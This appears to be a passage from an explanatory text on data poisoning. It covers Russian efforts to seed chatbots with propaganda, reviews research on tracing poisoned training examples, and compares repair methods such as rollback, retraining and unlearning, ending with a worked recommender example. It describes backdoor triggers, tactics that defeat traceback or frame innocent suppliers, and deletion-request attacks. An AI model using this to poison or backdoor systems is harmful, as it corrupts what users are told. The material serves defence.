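The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, think the sites may be meant for chatbots rather than people. They call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

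A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it found the claim while searching the web for an answer, or because the model learned it in training. Reports often confuse the two. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it less than 24 hours later. That is almost certainly too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page by search. Search probably also explains a case that Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, in which an AI search answer picked up a false story about rabies that members of an anti-AI forum had spread.

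Studies of Russian propaganda in chatbots give very different figures, probably largely because their questions differed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts. According to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to gaps in reliable coverage, not manipulation.

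Later tests fit that explanation. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI says this happens because the models search for pages on a topic and, when no mainstream site covers it, retrieve them from sites that do. In a test by the German broadcaster NDR, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, chatbots named the network as a source for only 2 of 30 questions.

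Evidence of intent is stronger for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, describes leaked documents that include a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The agency wanted to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The plan isn't evidence that any model learned from the pages.

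None of these findings shows how much of the propaganda is in any model's training data. Turning off a chatbot's search function gives a better test, but a false claim could still come from the state media that the network copies. The 250-document experiment, which Centrum.cz cites as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, tested responses to a trigger phrase, not answers about the news.

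Developers can check their own training data directly by counting the pages from the network's domains after crawling, after filtering and after removing duplicates, then searching for the same passages on other sites. The copying also weakens a defence that Carlini and colleagues suggest for web data, which is to trust content only if it appears on many different websites. A claim on 150 sites that all copied it from one Telegram channel has one source, so developers need to group the copies before counting sources.

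## Tracing and removing poison after it is found

Searching a whole dataset for poison is slow when nobody knows what to look for. One bad output, such as a product that doesn't belong on a recommendation list or a supplier's message in the spam folder, gives the operator a much better starting point. The work then goes in this order:

1. Save the model, its training data, the training script and settings, the input and the bad output.
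2. Reproduce the fault with the saved model, then retrain on the saved data to see whether the fault returns.
3. Find the training examples responsible.
4. Find out who supplied them and what else came from the same source.
5. Remove that material and repair the model.
6. Test the original fault again, along with variations of it.

The first step is to save the evidence, because routine retraining destroys it. The invented company drops mail from its training data after four weeks, so the attack messages may be gone by the time someone asks why a bid never arrived. If several retraining runs don't reproduce the fault, the cause may lie outside the data, such as in a script that has since changed.

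In a word-counting filter, step 3 is easy. The operator lists the words that raised the blocked message's spam score, then looks up the spam messages that contain them. This step is harder with a neural network because every training example adjusts the same parameters.

### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, trace a neural network's wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. They look for groups, because an attack usually needs many poisoned examples and each one contributes little. The method works as follows:

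1. For each training example, calculate how the parameters of the model's last layer would start to change if the model had to unlearn that example and give every label the same probability.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters by these changes.
3. Train a copy of the model further, so that it gives equal probabilities on one cluster and the usual labels on everything else.
4. Give this copy the input that caused the fault. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the cluster is innocent and the operator sets it aside.
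5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no cluster can be set aside.

Removing innocent data tends to strengthen the fault, because poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data. In one test on CIFAR-10, the model's average loss on the wrong answers corresponded to about 91% confidence in them. Unlearning an innocent cluster raised that confidence to about 98%, while unlearning a poisoned one cut it to 0.1%.

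Shan and colleagues tried six attacks, using 1,000 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. The table gives one result per attack. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: a yellow square as the trigger | 50,000 small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
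| Trojan: an optimised trigger | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical Backdoor: a pair of glasses as the trigger | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope: subtly altered images with correct labels | 50,000 small photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Witches' Brew: the same idea, but without access to a pretrained model | 1.3 million photographs | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware Backdoor: a pattern of file features as the trigger | 600,000 program files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

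The first three attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than a small group could usually supply. At that level, the BadNet result means the method flagged about 25 innocent images along with 4,945 poisoned ones. If only 50 images were poisoned and the method flagged innocent images at the same rate, about a third of its flags would be wrong. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since precision stayed above 98% for the last three attacks, which used less poison. Shan and colleagues didn't test the method on text or recommendations.

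The method missed about 55 of the BadNet images, but missed examples may matter little. When Shan and colleagues removed the images their method had missed in the glasses attack and retrained, the attack's success fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned images at random. An operator still needs to check this by retraining, because 50 examples were enough for some of the language model backdoors described earlier.

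The same procedure can show that an error was not caused by poison. An ordinary mistake depends on much of the training data, so unlearning either cluster affects it and the operator can't rule out either one. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 errors that were either ordinary mistakes or the result of manipulated inputs, and it attributed none of them to poison.

### Attempts to defeat the traceback

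Shan and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the method and could read all the training data. The attackers made poisoned examples resemble normal ones, split the poison into two groups, or added harmless examples to fill the gap between poisoned and normal data. Splitting had little effect because examples with the same trigger and purpose still ended up close together.

Helper examples did the most damage, though they also weakened the attack. On the face recogniser, 1,000 of them lowered precision from 99.8% to 96.3% and the attack's success from 99.8% to 64.3%. With 10,000, precision fell to 94.1% and the attack worked only 21% of the time. (The paper's overview says that no countermeasure cost as much as four points, which doesn't match this result.)

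More seriously, an attacker might design an input so that the traceback attributes the model's wrong answer to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the result and reliable provenance records to support it before anyone acts against a supplier.

### Influence estimates

Influence functions score each training example separately. They estimate how much the model's loss on a particular output would rise if the operator removed one example and retrained:

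influence of example *z* on output *q* = *g*<sub>q</sub> × *H*<sup>−1</sup> × *g*<sub>z</sub>

The gradients *g*<sub>q</sub> and *g*<sub>z</sub> show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the output and on the example, respectively. The Hessian, *H*, measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the parameters. In a model with one parameter, gradients of 2 and 6 and an *H* of 4 give an influence of 3. If the data constrained the parameter ten times as strongly, *H* would be 40 and the influence would be 0.3.

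The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. Influence estimates can still be slow. Shan and colleagues stopped an influence calculation on 1.3 million photographs after 15 days on four graphics processors (GPUs), while their own method took under two and a half hours on one GPU. On the smaller photographs, influence scores found the BadNet poison with precision and recall both below 69%.

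Later approximations run on language models, but their results are uneven. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They checked what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the set they had left out. The share was up to 86% for one grammatical pattern, but for facts it was at best 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia. For example, many high-scoring sentences mentioned Paris without saying that it is the capital of France.

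Influence scores also had trouble tracing facts in larger models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues reported in 2025 that documents supporting a fact ranked among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues found the same year that a keyword search was better at finding text that stated a fact. An operator should try a keyword search first, since it takes almost no resources. None of these tests involved poison, so they don't show how well influence scores would find a backdoor in a large model.

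Checking the scores can also take a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), confirming influence estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that without such a check, wrong scores can lead to "unwarranted blame". *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone could pick whichever method supports the accusation they want to make. Operators can guard against this by choosing the method before they see any results, and by using high scores only to decide which examples to investigate.

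### Rollback and retraining

Restoring an earlier version of the model is the quickest repair, but that version has to predate the poison, so the operator needs to know when the first poisoned example arrived, not when someone noticed the fault. The older version also lacks everything the model has learned since. If the poison stays in the training data, the next scheduled retraining will bring the fault back.

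Retraining without the poisoned source removes its influence completely if the operator has found all the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that retraining fails when unidentified poison remains, because the new model learns the trigger again. Operators can retrain with less computation if they have split their data by account, trained a separate model on each part, and let the models vote. If there are a hundred models and ten fake accounts supplied the poison, at most ten models need retraining.

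Deleting only part of an attacker's data can start an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds examples that together hardly change the model, then asks the operator to delete the ones that mask the poison. An operator who honours a deletion request should therefore check what else came from the same source, and test the model after the next retraining.

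### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular examples by adjusting the existing model instead of retraining it. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several under generous conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and a tenth of the computing used in the original training. The table shows the accuracy of an image classifier after an availability attack on its 50,000 training images. Each repair made ten passes over the data.

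| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining from scratch without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB: stay close to the old model on clean data, move away from it on poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
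| Gradient ascent: training to get the poisoned examples wrong | 10% | 10% |

Retraining from scratch worked best for the same amount of computation, so unlearning saved no computation here. Two methods left the model less accurate than the attack had, and gradient ascent left it no more accurate than random guessing.

Targeted attacks were harder to undo. Pawelczyk and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on film reviews, falsely labeling those that mentioned Disney, and no method fully removed the effect. Gradient ascent partly removed a targeted attack on the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. One explanation they propose is that poison moves a model's parameters much further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't fully reverse the change.

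Later methods have done better in some settings. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) studies models that many computers train together without a central server. Its method cut a backdoor's success rate from over 90% to about 10%, the same as retraining. Ordinary further training cut it to about 18%, and two other methods to about 35% and 60%. Schoepf and Foster's method, with only part of the poison identified, lost an average of 1.41% accuracy, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports better results than competing methods even when the operator has found only 10% of the bad data.

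These successes may not carry over to other attacks. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type of poisoning, even when the operator knew every poisoned example. One method kept the model accurate after unlearning 2,500 falsely labelled images but not after 5,000.

A backdoor may also survive unlearning in another form. Gradient ascent can redirect it to a different label, according to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers searched poisoned image classifiers for other triggers that caused the same fault, then trained the classifiers to label images correctly despite those triggers. On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks still worked more than 95% of the time. Testing only the trigger that exposed the fault could therefore make a failed repair look successful.

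### A recommender case

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples finds an obscure product on the list of items similar to its popular product. The attacker has used 48 fake accounts, about twice the 23 needed, but the shop doesn't know this yet. Its investigation uses a different provenance field at each step:

| Step | Field needed | Result | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the data and reproduce the list | Content hashes and script versions | The saved data gives the same list | A later change to the data or a script could explain the fault |
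| Find who used both products | Account | 53 accounts | The shop has a total but no names |
| Look for links between them | Payment code | 23 accounts share one card | All 53 look alike |
| Look for related accounts | Sign-up batch | 25 more of the 53 registered in the same two hours as the 23 | The 25 stay in the data |
| Remove the accounts and recalculate | Account on every interaction | The product leaves the list | The shop has to return to an older table |
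| Check what else the accounts did | Time received and account | Other products to test | The shop can't tell which older tables are clean |

Influence estimates wouldn't have replaced the payment and sign-up records, because they don't distinguish the fake accounts from the genuine ones. Five of the 53 accounts belong to genuine customers, but removing any one of the 53 lowers the product's similarity to the popular item by the same amount, about 0.002.

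The shop recalculates the similarities after each removal:

| Accounts removed | Obscure product | Rival for the last place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.107 |
| The 23 that share a card | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| All 48 | 0.025 | 0.110 |

If the shop had stopped after finding 23 accounts, the remaining 25 would have kept the product on the list. Removing all 48 returns the product's similarity to its pre-attack level. The five genuine customers stay in the data because they registered at different times and share no card with the others.

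Another 12 accounts signed up in the same two hours but never used the obscure product. They could belong to honest customers, or the attacker could be saving them for later. The shop leaves them out of the calculation until someone checks them, but doesn't ban them. It then recalculates the list for every other product that the 48 accounts used, because the same accounts may have promoted something that nobody has complained about.
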